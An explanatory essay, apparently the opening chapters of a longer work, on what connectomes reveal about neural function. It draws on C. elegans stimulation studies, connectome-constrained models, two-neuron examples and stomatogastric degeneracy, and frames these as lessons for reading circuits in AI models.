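# Inferring function from wiring: what connectomics and network biology teach about reading AI circuits

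## What does a wiring map record, and what would it mean to read function from it?

A wiring map records which parts of a network connect to which. Some maps also give each connection's strength and its sign, meaning whether it raises or lowers activity at the receiving end, but many give neither. The wiring map of a nervous system is called a connectome. Anatomists usually make one by cutting the tissue into very thin slices, imaging them with an electron microscope and following every nerve fibre from slice to slice. They have done this for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about three hundred neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 400 times as many.

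Much of the motive for inferring function from wiring is the idea that a neuron's inputs and outputs define its function more faithfully than anything else. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) open *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* with this claim. A more cautious view is also common. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) called knowledge of the wiring probably necessary for understanding a nervous system and perhaps not sufficient. Fifteen years and many fly studies later, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion in *Connectomes*. How much we can learn from a map depends on what it contains and on which of several meanings of "function" we use.

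### Three kinds of network

In a nervous system the parts are neurons, cells that collect signals through branched fibres (dendrites) and pass them on through another fibre, the axon. Most signals between neurons cross chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that excites or inhibits the next. Some neurons also share gap junctions, channels that let electric current flow directly from cell to cell.

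Transcription factors connect the genes in a gene regulatory network. They are proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and raise or lower the rate at which the cell reads it. Kyllmann and Keesey describe one such connection that fly researchers use as a tool. The transcription factor GAL4 switches on any gene that sits behind a DNA sequence called UAS. If a fly makes GAL4 in only one type of neuron, researchers can put a gene behind UAS so that only those neurons make its protein, such as one that lets light switch the cell on or off.

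An AI model consists of units that each hold a number. The connection between two units is a weight. The model multiplies one unit's output by the weight and adds the result to the other unit's input.

### The rate equation

A single equation, the rate equation, serves as a rough description of many such networks:

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) + uᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, measured as voltage or firing rate, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that activity changes. The time constant τᵢ determines how quickly the neuron responds. The term −xᵢ is a leak, which makes activity fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value after one time constant if there is no input. The sum adds up the input from every other neuron j. The response curve f converts the sender's activity into output, and is often zero below a threshold and a straight line above it. Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from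 j to i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The term uᵢ is input from outside the network, such as light falling on a photoreceptor.

In a gene network, xᵢ can represent the concentration of a protein and −xᵢ its breakdown. An AI model without loops has no time variable, and it computes each layer of units once from the layer before.

A connectome supplies the places where W is not zero, and it supplies the number of synapses at each of them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, show precisely how much of the equation that covers. They built a connectome-constrained model, a simulation that allows connections only where the connectome has them and fits or assumes the remaining quantities. In it, each weight is a product of three factors:

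weight = strength of a single synapse × sign × number of synapses

Only the last factor came from the electron microscope. The signs came mostly from data on which transmitters and receptors each cell type makes, with guesses for a minority of types. The team had no measurement of the first factor, so they found values for it by training the simulation to detect motion in film clips.

The simulation has 45,669 neurons. A network of about that size with unrestricted wiring would have roughly 2.2 billion unknown numbers. Treating every column of the fly's eye as a copy of the same circuit, which is an approximation, cuts this to about 3 million, and limiting connections to a reach of five columns cuts it to 384,605. The connectome's list of which cell types connect brings the total to 55,185, and its synapse counts bring it to 734, provided that strength is proportional to count. The map greatly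 narrowed the problem, but it did not supply any of the remaining 734 numbers, which are 604 synaptic strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages.

### What the map leaves out

The most troublesome omission is sign, meaning whether a connection excites or inhibits. Software can predict a neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, though with errors, and the transmitter alone does not determine the sign. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that glutamate in the fly can excite or inhibit, depending on the receiving cell's receptor. The fly photoreceptor R8 probably releases two transmitters, so Lappalainen and colleagues treated its output as inhibitory onto cells that make a histamine receptor and excitatory onto the others. Even molecular evidence can suggest the wrong sign. In an example from Randi and colleagues, the worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner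 AIY through glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

The strength of a connection is nearly as hard to infer from a wiring map. A synapse count doesn't measure how readily each synapse releases its transmitter or how many receptors are on the receiving side. Kyllmann and Keesey note that the relation between count and effect is poorly understood and may not be linear.

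A two-neuron example shows how much a circuit's behavior depends on these two quantities. Suppose two neurons contact each other, and each has an outside input of 1 and the threshold response curve (threshold at zero). The map shows the same two arrows whatever the weights are. If both weights are +0.5, each neuron settles at an activity of 2. If both are −0.5, each settles at two-thirds. If both are −2, whichever neuron starts slightly ahead silences the other and stays on, so the pair stores which one was ahead. If both are +2, activity grows without limit.

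An image of dead tissue doesn't show time constants or response curves either. This matters most for computations that compare the present with the recent past. A motion detector, for example, must compare the light at one point now with the light at a neighbouring point a moment ago, which requires some of its signals to be delayed.

Other signals bypass the synapses. Reconstructions of chemical synapses usually miss gap junctions, although the worm's map includes them. Neuropeptides, and monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin, can drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that the sender never touches. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) found that in the worm these signals act largely outside the synaptic wiring. In *Learning dynamic representations of the functional connectome in neurobiological networks* (2024), Dyballa, Lang and colleagues conclude that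 each type of signal defines its own connectome. The worm's sensory neuron AWB has one set of neighbours by chemical synapse and another by gap junction, and neither map shows which set governs it at a given moment. Some of the drifting substances also change the strength of existing synapses, as learning does, so W itself varies with the animal's state and history. A map made once, from one animal, cannot show how it varies.

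### Activity, computation, behaviour

If someone filled in all of these quantities, what they could claim to know would depend on which of three levels of function they meant. The first is activity, meaning which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. The second is computation, the operation that relates a circuit's input to its output, such as detecting motion or holding a value steady. The third is the behaviour the circuit serves, including the goal of that behaviour. Writers on connectomes often move from one level to the next without saying so, but each step requires information that the previous one did not.

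The knee-jerk reflex is one of the simplest neural circuits. A tap below the kneecap stretches the quadriceps, the muscle at the front of the thigh, and stretch sensors inside the muscle fire. The University of Oregon textbook chapter *Spinal Reflexes* describes the wiring. The sensory fibre enters the spinal cord and contacts the quadriceps motor neurons directly. It also contacts interneurons, cells that link other neurons, and these contact the motor neurons of the hamstring, the opposing muscle at the back of the thigh.

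To predict activity from this map, one also has to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The direct synapse excites, and the interneurons release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, so the quadriceps contracts, the hamstring relaxes and the leg kicks. This isn't enough to predict the size of the response, which can change while the wiring stays the same. *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion* (2013) reports that the same one-synapse pathway responds more weakly in walking than in quiet standing. According to *The neuromechanics of the soleus for fall prevention in aging* (2026), reflex strength drops when a person goes from sitting to standing and often rises when something threatens the person's balance.

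The computation is harder to read from the wiring. *The evolution of muscle spindles* (2024) describes the stretch reflex as resisting disturbances from a set point and as several times more sensitive to small disturbances than to large ones. This resistance is negative feedback, but the direct pathway contains no inhibitory synapse. The feedback is negative because a contracting muscle shortens, which reduces the stretch on its own sensors. No connectome records that link, because it runs through the leg, so even a perfect simulation of the spinal neurons alone would miss the computation.

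Shemmell (2015), in *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*, recounts a decades-long debate over the purpose of the stretch reflex's resistance. Physiologists first thought the reflex corrected disturbances of posture. Measurements then showed that its contractions are too weak to do this, and others proposed that it regulates the stiffness of the muscle and thereby of the limb. A slower part of the response, which appears to involve the brain's motor cortex, complicates both accounts because it changes with whether the person means to resist a push or go along with it. The debate relied on measurements of force, comparisons between tasks and what the person was trying to do, while the basic wiring was not in dispute.

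There are also general limits on what wiring can reveal about computation. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) examines what a wiring diagram can establish when the physiology of the neurons is missing and the circuit's function may be unknown too. At most, the diagram can show that a network with this wiring could not perform a particular computation, whatever the details of its neurons. Few computations can be ruled out this way if one assumes little about the neurons. The paper proves that, under its basic neuron model, every network whose signals never loop back has an equivalent with a depth of two that performs exactly the same computation. Depth is one of the simplest features of a wiring map, but beyond a depth of two it cannot rule out any computation without further assumptions about the neurons.

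Proposed tests of whether we understand a circuit tend to focus on its activity. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) suggests three benchmarks: simulating a circuit's activity accurately, predicting what happens when someone silences neurons or cuts connections, and generating artificial connectomes indistinguishable from real ones. Meeting them would be a great achievement, but a simulation as opaque as the brain itself could meet all three and still leave us with no idea what the circuit computes.

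### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to infer function from known wiring, and the inverse problem is to infer wiring from known activity. Biologists face the inverse problem when they can record a network's activity but cannot trace its connections, as is usually the case with gene networks.

The rate equation shows why the inverse problem is hard. When activity has settled, the left side is zero and xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) + uᵢ. Suppose an experimenter records all 300 neurons of a network under 20 conditions and knows the response curves and the inputs. Each condition gives one equation for the weights onto neuron i, so there are 20 equations for 300 unknowns, and the weights can change in at least 280 independent ways without worsening the fit. *Tensor formalism for predicting synaptic connections with ensemble modeling or optimization* (2023) treats this version of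 the problem, with settled activity known for every neuron. If a connectome shows that only 15 neurons contact neuron i, the other 285 weights are zero, and 20 conditions can be enough to determine the remaining 15.

Real cases can be ambiguous with far fewer cells. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls working with Judith Eisen on the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives stomach muscles. They found "to our horror" that nine different circuits among three types of neuron were consistent with all their recordings. They identified the actual circuit by inactivating single neurons and pairs of neurons with light and observing what changed.

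The problem there was identifiability, meaning whether the available data single out one mechanism or fit several equally well. The solution was a perturbation, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what it causes. Recordings alone are weaker evidence because two neurons that rise and fall together may drive one another or may both follow a third. Randi and colleagues therefore stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. An effect measured this way is called a functional connection. It includes every path the signal takes, so two neurons can be functionally connected without sharing a synapse.

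A system is degenerate when different parameters or mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Better recordings of the behaviour will not remove degeneracy, because it is a property of the system rather than the data. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021), a critique of connectomics, observes that neurobiology is full of such cases, and equally full of single circuits that serve several functions.

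Patterns in the map itself need a different kind of check. If many pairs of neurons contact each other in both directions, a researcher needs to know how many such pairs would occur by chance. They can estimate this with a null model, a randomised network that keeps some properties of the real one, such as the number of connections on each neuron.

Engineers have every weight, sign and response curve of an AI model, and they can get its exact activity by running it. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, starts with all of this information. Is knowing every weight also enough to work out the computation, and could it ever reveal intent, a lasting disposition to choose actions for the sake of their expected outcome?

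## What has the complete wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans explained?

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* for forty years, longer than for any other animal. Even before it was published in full, it helped them explain how the worm escapes from a touch. It has helped much less in explaining activity in the worm's head, and biologists still disagree about whether the problem is the diagram or how they have used it.

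### Making the map

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, started the project in the 1960s to find out how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour. He looked for an animal that was easy to breed, had some interesting behaviour and was small enough to map completely with an electron microscope (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). *C. elegans* is a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite, which makes both eggs and sperm, has 302 neurons.

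Nichol Thomson cut the worms into thin slices. John White wrote software to trace the neurons from slice to slice, but the job was too big for the laboratory's room-sized computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory. White and Eileen Southgate traced the neurons by hand instead, writing coloured numbers on large prints, one number for each neuron. The work took 15 years. No set of slices covered a whole worm, so they combined slices from several animals, matching neurons by their positions and connections, which differed little from worm to worm. The map that White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner published in 1986 had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles.

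Brenner cared a great deal about completeness. When a sceptic suspected an undiscovered connection, the answer was "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" The tracing was accurate. According to Emmons, biologists found a single mistake when they later made the neurons glow in living worms. But the map had a large gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* filled it with new reconstructions. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, count 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions in that revised version, which leaves out the 20 neurons of the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat.

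In 2019 Steven Cook and colleagues published new maps of both sexes. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues added maps of the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages. With maps of several individuals, biologists could see that the wiring varies between them. Randi and colleagues, who used connectomes from four individual worms, point to connections that appear in only one. Modellers often use the total size of the synapses between two cells as the weight of the connection. *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* acknowledges that this assumes stronger connections have larger synapses.

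### The touch circuit

A worm backs away when stroked near the head with an eyebrow hair and moves forward when stroked near the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, worked out the pathway behind these responses. It consists of six touch receptor neurons, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons.

The team needed several kinds of evidence to explain how the worm responds to touch. Microscope images revealed candidate touch receptors, a set of neurons that run just beneath the skin and contain unusually large microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen a cell. The wiring suggested what each one does, since receptors in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and those in the head to the circuit for backward movement. To test these ideas, the team used a laser to kill the cells that would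 have developed into particular neurons, and watched how the grown worms behaved. Worms without the receptors did not react when touched with a hair.

The team needed both the wiring map and the laser. A wiring map does not show whether a neuron responds to touch, and killing cells can show which ones a behaviour needs but not the order in which the signal passes through them. The team also knew a good deal about the motor neurons at the output end of the circuit. Their shapes had suggested that one group drives forward movement and another backward, and White, Sulston and Chalfie had confirmed this with the laser. Emmons adds that the pig parasite *Ascaris*, a relative of *C. elegans* a hundred times its length, has matching motor neurons large enough to record from with electrodes. Those recordings showed that the neurons drive the body-wall muscles.

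A mutation later provided an unplanned test of the wiring. Worms with a defective *unc-4* gene swim forward normally, but if something touches their head they curl up instead of reversing. White traced their neurons and found a wiring error that matches this behaviour. Some of the motor neurons for backward movement had lost their usual input and were receiving input from the interneurons for forward movement.

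This success came on an unusually easy problem, with a simple stimulus, two possible responses and a short path from skin to muscle. The neurons in the head, which control most of the worm's behaviour, have so many cross-connections that a few steps lead from almost any neuron to almost any other. White and colleagues could see a general flow from sensory neurons to muscles there, but no clear circuits. The behaviours these neurons control are also less predictable. A worm looking for food turns more often when conditions get worse, but nobody can say when it will next turn. Nearly four decades after the first map, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many neurons were still unknown.

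### Comparing the map with activity

To compare the connectome with activity across the whole head, biologists first had to identify each neuron in their recordings. Eviatar Yemini and colleagues solved this in 2021 with a strain of worm whose neurons glow in a fixed pattern of colours. They found no correlation between their recordings and the connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025). An independent team replicated the finding a year later. Yemini recalls that some researchers refused to believe it, while others thought it as natural as the difference between hardware and software.

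The finding is less damning than it sounds, because the activity of two neurons can be correlated without any connection between them, and a strong synapse has no visible effect while the sending neuron is silent. Recordings of spontaneous activity can show the effects of only those neurons that happen to be active. A fairer test is to stimulate the neurons one at a time.

Randi and colleagues did this in 113 worms. They bred worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein and a second protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does in an active neuron. They held each worm still, switched on one neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head. They repeated this with another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes. They measured the effect of one neuron on another for 23,433 ordered pairs, 66 per cent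 of all the possible pairs in the head.

They counted 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, as functionally connected, with a threshold at which about one in twenty accepted connections should be a false alarm. They used a second test to identify pairs with no functional connection, and left undecided the many pairs that passed neither test. Pairs with a direct synapse or gap junction were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the chance fell with each extra step in the wiring between them. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed the test for having no functional connection.

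A synapse may work even when stimulating one neuron produces no response in the other, because signals along other routes can cancel its effect. Suppose neuron A excites B directly, and also excites C, which inhibits B equally strongly. Stimulating A may then leave B unchanged although every synapse works. To account for indirect routes, the team simulated the whole network, using weights from the connectome, signs from data on gene activity, and standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

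The agreement was poor, with an R² below zero. R² compares a model's errors with those of a very crude guess, which is to predict the average for every case:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured response of pair i, ŷᵢ is the predicted response and ȳ is the average of all the measured responses. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The score can be negative even after fitting, because the team converted simulated voltages into calcium signals by multiplying them all by one fitted number, so a predicted response of zero stayed zero. For example, if three pairs have measured responses of 2, 3 and 1 and the model predicts 0, 0 and 1, its squared errors add up to 13. Guessing the average, 2, for every pair gives squared errors that add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 13/2, or −5.5. Similarly,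 some pairs in the worm responded strongly although their predicted response was close to zero.

The wiring can carry some information even when R² is negative. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have larger responses than the others, so the simulation helped somewhat in guessing which pairs would respond, though very little in guessing how strongly.

The assumed weights and signs were an obvious possible source of error, so the team fitted both to the measurements, still allowing connections only where the connectome has them. The agreement improved but remained poor, which led the team to look for signals that do not travel along the wiring.

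### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neurons store neuropeptides and some other transmitters in small packages called dense-core vesicles. Worms with a defective *unc-31* gene cannot properly release the contents of these vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 such worms and found a smaller proportion of functional connections. The responses also agreed better with the wiring-based predictions, though still poorly.

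The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the response shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four individual connectomes.

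A search for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons with a functional connection in normal worms and none in the mutants. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed any pair that communicates both through the wiring and outside it. These signals were also fast, some taking less than a second, although biologists mostly think of neuropeptides as slow regulators of how excitable a neuron is. Brenner's reply to the sceptic was right about wires, but neurons also communicate without them. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, have since mapped the possible neuropeptide connections as a separate network.

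The experiment had limits. The worms were immobilised, and the added genes made them sluggish: when free to move, they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, against 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses in the same pair of neurons also varied between trials and between animals, sometimes in sign. If the simulation's assumptions about timing or response curves were wrong, they caused some of the disagreement attributed to the connectome. But RID's effects and the silent wired pairs do not depend on the simulation.

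### Modules and hubs

Perhaps the wiring predicts the broad organisation of signalling even if it fails for individual pairs. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this on 188 head neurons. They compared a network of 3,250 wired connections with a network of 1,151 functional connections from the stimulation experiment. In each they looked for modules, which are groups of neurons with similar connection patterns.

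The wiring network had 20 modules and the signalling network had six. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand score of 0.105, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The different numbers of modules don't seem to explain the low score, since it fell to 0.002 when the team forced both networks to have six modules and to 0.014 when both had 20. The number of modules found in a wiring map depends on the method. In the 2024 analysis, Emmons applied a different method to maps of the whole animal and found ten modules, which correspond to broad categories of behaviour.

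The exception was the pharynx, whose neurons formed a module in both networks, probably because they have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Even this module was less isolated in the signalling network than in the wiring.

The two networks also differed in their hubs, the neurons with very many connections. Each network has a group of hubs that are densely connected to one another, but only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help to drive backward movement, belong to both groups. Across all 188 neurons, the correlation between the number of wired connections and the number of functional connections was only 0.22. Part of the difference may come from uneven measurement, because neurons that the experimenters observed more often tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71). Dvali and colleagues found that the hubs had more connections than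 this uneven measurement could explain.

Someone with only the wiring map would therefore have picked the wrong neurons as the most influential, except for one pair. They would also have drawn most of the boundaries between groups in the wrong places, though they would have been right about the pharynx.

### The case for the wiring

The strongest reply comes from the same laboratory. Creamer, Leifer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, did not try to predict activity from the connectome alone. They built a connectome-constrained model and fitted it to recordings from the stimulation experiment. The model is a linear dynamical system with noise. In its simplest form, such a model calculates the activity of all the neurons at the next moment from their activity now:

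x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

The list x(t) contains the activity of every neuron, u(t) is the experimenter's stimulation, and B specifies how that stimulation acts on each neuron. The matrix A contains the weights, with zeros wherever the connectome has no synapse. Such a model can still predict that one neuron will respond to another when no synapse connects them directly. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5, and neuron 2 excites neuron 3 with a weight of 0.5, then one unit of activity in neuron 1 becomes 0.5 in neuron 2 after one step and 0.25 in neuron 3 after two.

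The team stimulated neurons in the fitted model and compared the results with responses in worms that had not been used to fit it. Worms differ, so responses measured in some worms predict those in others imperfectly, and no model of a typical worm can be expected to do much better. The model predicted the responses 92 per cent as well as other worms' responses did, which is not the same as explaining 92 per cent of the activity. If responses from two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses.

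A flexible model might fit the data well whatever its wiring, so the controls matter more than the quality of the fit. When the team shuffled the connectome but kept the number of allowed connections the same, the model did much worse. Which neurons connect to which evidently made a difference, although the strength of this evidence depends on what the shuffling preserves. Allowing connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions. The model also used the activity of some neurons to predict the activity of others that the team had hidden from it.

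Other models have given similar results. *Connectome-constrained Latent Variable Model of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (2022) reported that restricting a model to the connectome's connections improves its predictions for hidden neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the neurons just before the motor neurons. The model's activity closely resembles the worm's. It takes its connections from the connectome, but fits its parameters to recordings and uses recorded activity as the input from the rest of the brain.

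### How both results can hold

Most of the conflict arises because the two teams used the connectome differently. Randi and colleagues mainly tested whether someone could predict responses from the wiring plus reasonable guesses about everything else, and found that this failed. Creamer and colleagues fitted a model's weights to the data while limiting it to the real wiring, and their model could match the responses. A wiring map can be a poor basis for prediction by itself and still greatly narrow the search for the right model. Kyllmann and Keesey describe the same distinction, in which the connectome specifies which neurons can affect one another, but only perturbation can reveal how strongly they do.

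The mismatch in modules and hubs also fits this picture. Modules in the wiring depend on direct connections, while a measured response combines every route from one neuron to another. Signals that pass through several neurons can therefore blur the boundaries between modules, even if they travel only through the wiring. A neuron with many synapses may have little influence if those synapses are weak or their effects cancel out.

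The 2023 study also fitted weights and signs to the data, but its agreement stayed poor. The two fits differed in several ways, including the model of the neurons and the measure of success, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. The earlier study scored its model against a perfect R² of 1, which was unattainable because the responses varied so much and the team had measured some pairs only once. The later one scored its model against the reproducibility of the data. Noise alone would pull R² towards zero but not below it, so the original predictions must also have been wrong. Noise could account for more of the mismatch that remained after fitting.

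The role of signals outside the synapses is still in dispute. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Extra connections did not help the model, which supports his view. But each extra connection adds a weight that must be estimated, and with too little data a model may not benefit even from a real connection. Matthew Creamer accepts that variation between worms may have led the team to underestimate signalling outside the synapses, and that such signalling may be very important for any individual connection.

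A fitted model can also predict a neuron's response correctly but send the signal along the wrong route. Almost any two neurons in the head have some wired path between them. RID, for example, reaches URX in two steps if we count single synapses found in only one worm out of four. If the model's connectome includes such a path, fitting could strengthen it until it reproduces an effect that a neuropeptide really causes. Experiments could catch this mistake, because a signal that travels along the wires should survive in the *unc-31* mutants and should stop when a neuron in the middle of the path is silenced. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who took no part in the work, told The Transmitter that the model provides evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity, but that the source of that causality is hidden inside the model. Buelow suggested testing it on a part of the network that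 biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

In September 2026, Sar and colleagues still described the exact relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. They stimulated neurons in a simulation built on the connectome and grouped those that responded alike. The neurons of the locomotion circuits fell largely into separate groups, while those for sensing chemicals and touch were spread over several. Gap junctions strongly influenced the grouping. These results are useful predictions about which circuits work as separate units, but they cannot show that the wiring explains activity in the real worm, because the study simulated that activity from the wiring.

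### What a full reverse engineering would need

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) argue that biologists have lacked the right data. They think a shortage of data held back OpenWorm, an earlier project that tried to simulate the worm from published findings. Behaviour alone cannot supply the missing numbers, because different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour (degeneracy).

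They propose to measure how each neuron's output depends on all its inputs, including neuropeptides. They would then combine these measurements into a computer simulation of the nervous system, connected to a simulated body and environment. The simulation should reproduce the worm's basic behaviours, such as crawling, feeding and egg-laying, and respond to any stimulation as the real animal does. Afterwards, they would run experiments on the simulation to work out what the neurons compute.

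They estimate that this requires about 900,000 seconds of recording from the whole nervous system, such as ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. (This is 250 hours, not 250 days as the paper states.) The estimate is rough because nobody yet knows how complicated each neuron's behaviour is. One automated setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year. Randi and colleagues recorded for at most 75 hours and had time for about 9,000 stimulations, so the proposal needs a little over three times as much recording but ten times as many stimulations. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings helped somewhat, but stimulation helped far more.

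The experiments would also have to stimulate neurons in combination. Neuron B may respond to A only when C is active, and stimulating neurons one at a time can easily miss this. Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. A flash would then activate a different random set of neurons in each worm, usually one to three.

They also want to map the wiring of some of the same worms after the recordings, and to locate important molecules such as receptors. Boyden and Körding stress this point in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025). The existing data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine, and there are not enough data to model the whole animal. Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues converted many recordings and maps into a common format in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural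 Activity and Connectivity Data* (2025). This makes them easier to analyse together, but a recording from one worm still has to be matched with the wiring of another.

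## Why can one wiring diagram produce different behaviour?

Simulations built from the worm's connectome, with reasonable guesses about everything else, predicted its neurons' responses badly. The guesses matter so much because a circuit's activity can change completely while its wiring stays the same, even in a circuit of two neurons.

### Two neurons with the same arrows

Suppose that two neurons inhibit each other with equal strength w, and that each receives a steady outside input of 1. With time constants of 1 and the threshold response curve, the rate equation for the pair is

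dx₁/dt = −x₁ − w x₂ + 1

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − w x₁ + 1

as long as both neurons are active. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the difference between them, d = x₁ − x₂:

dd/dt = (w − 1) d

The leak shrinks the difference between the two neurons' activities at a rate of 1, and the inhibition widens it at a rate of w. If w is 0.5, any difference dies away and both neurons settle at the same activity. If w is 1.5, the difference grows. When the neurons start at 0.405 and 0.395, the weaker one falls silent after about nine time constants. The other settles at an activity of 1 and inhibits the weaker one by 1.5. This is more than the weaker neuron's input of 1, so it stays silent and the pair works as a switch.

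Many neurons also tire, firing less after a period of strong activity. A slow quantity aᵢ can represent this. It builds up while neuron i is active and subtracts from its input:

τₐ daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + g f(xᵢ)

Here g is the strength of the fatigue and τₐ is its time constant. With w = 1.5, g = 1 and τₐ = 20, the winning neuron's activity falls from 1 towards 0.5. Once its activity drops below two-thirds, the neuron inhibits its partner too weakly to cancel the partner's input. After about a dozen neuronal time constants, the partner starts to fire, silences the first neuron and begins to tire too. The two neurons alternate for as long as the input lasts.

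So one pair of neurons settles, one stores a choice and one produces a rhythm, even though all three have the same wiring map of two neurons and two inhibitory arrows.

Animals use pairs like this to produce rhythms. The leech's heartbeat depends on pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and fire in alternating bursts (Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese, *Analyzing how neuronal parameters influence network activity*, 2011). In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity* (2012), Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese simulated such a pair and varied eight conductances in every combination. A conductance measures how easily current flows through a type of channel in the cell or through a synapse. The 10,321,920 versions of the pair fell into ten groups by their activity. In some groups both cells were silent or fired steadily, and in another the two cells behaved differently from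 each other.

The example with fatigue also shows degeneracy. If one neuron starts slightly ahead, the pair alternates whenever w lies between 1 + 1/τₐ and 1 + g. With τₐ = 20, a pair with w = 1.5 and g = 1 alternates, as does one with w = 3 and g = 3. But a pair with w = 3 and g = 1 does not, because the active neuron inhibits its partner too strongly even when fatigued. A model that combines accurate measurements of inhibition from one animal and fatigue from another could therefore fail to alternate, even if the pair alternates in both animals.

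### One stomach rhythm from thousands of different circuits

Biologists have studied degeneracy most closely in the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters. One circuit in this ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker of three electrically coupled neurons, one called AB and two called PD, starts each cycle. Its burst inhibits the LP neuron and the five to eight PY neurons. When the inhibition ends, these neurons rebound and fire bursts, first LP and then PY. LP also inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other.

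The wiring of this circuit is well known, but Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) note that it generates many different patterns when experimenters apply neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how cells and synapses respond. A neuromodulator can make a cell more excitable or a synapse stronger without adding or removing a connection. In the two-neuron example, the pair settles when w is 0.5, but a neuromodulator that raised w to 1.5 would turn it into a switch.

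Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely an animal must set the properties of its cells and synapses to produce the normal rhythm. They reduced the circuit to seven synapses and three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. This gave 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapses, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits. The team simulated all of them, which took several months.

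About 20 per cent of the circuits (4,047,375) fired their bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team used recordings from 99 lobsters to set a normal range for 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. About 2.2 per cent of all the circuits (452,516) were within the normal range on all 15.

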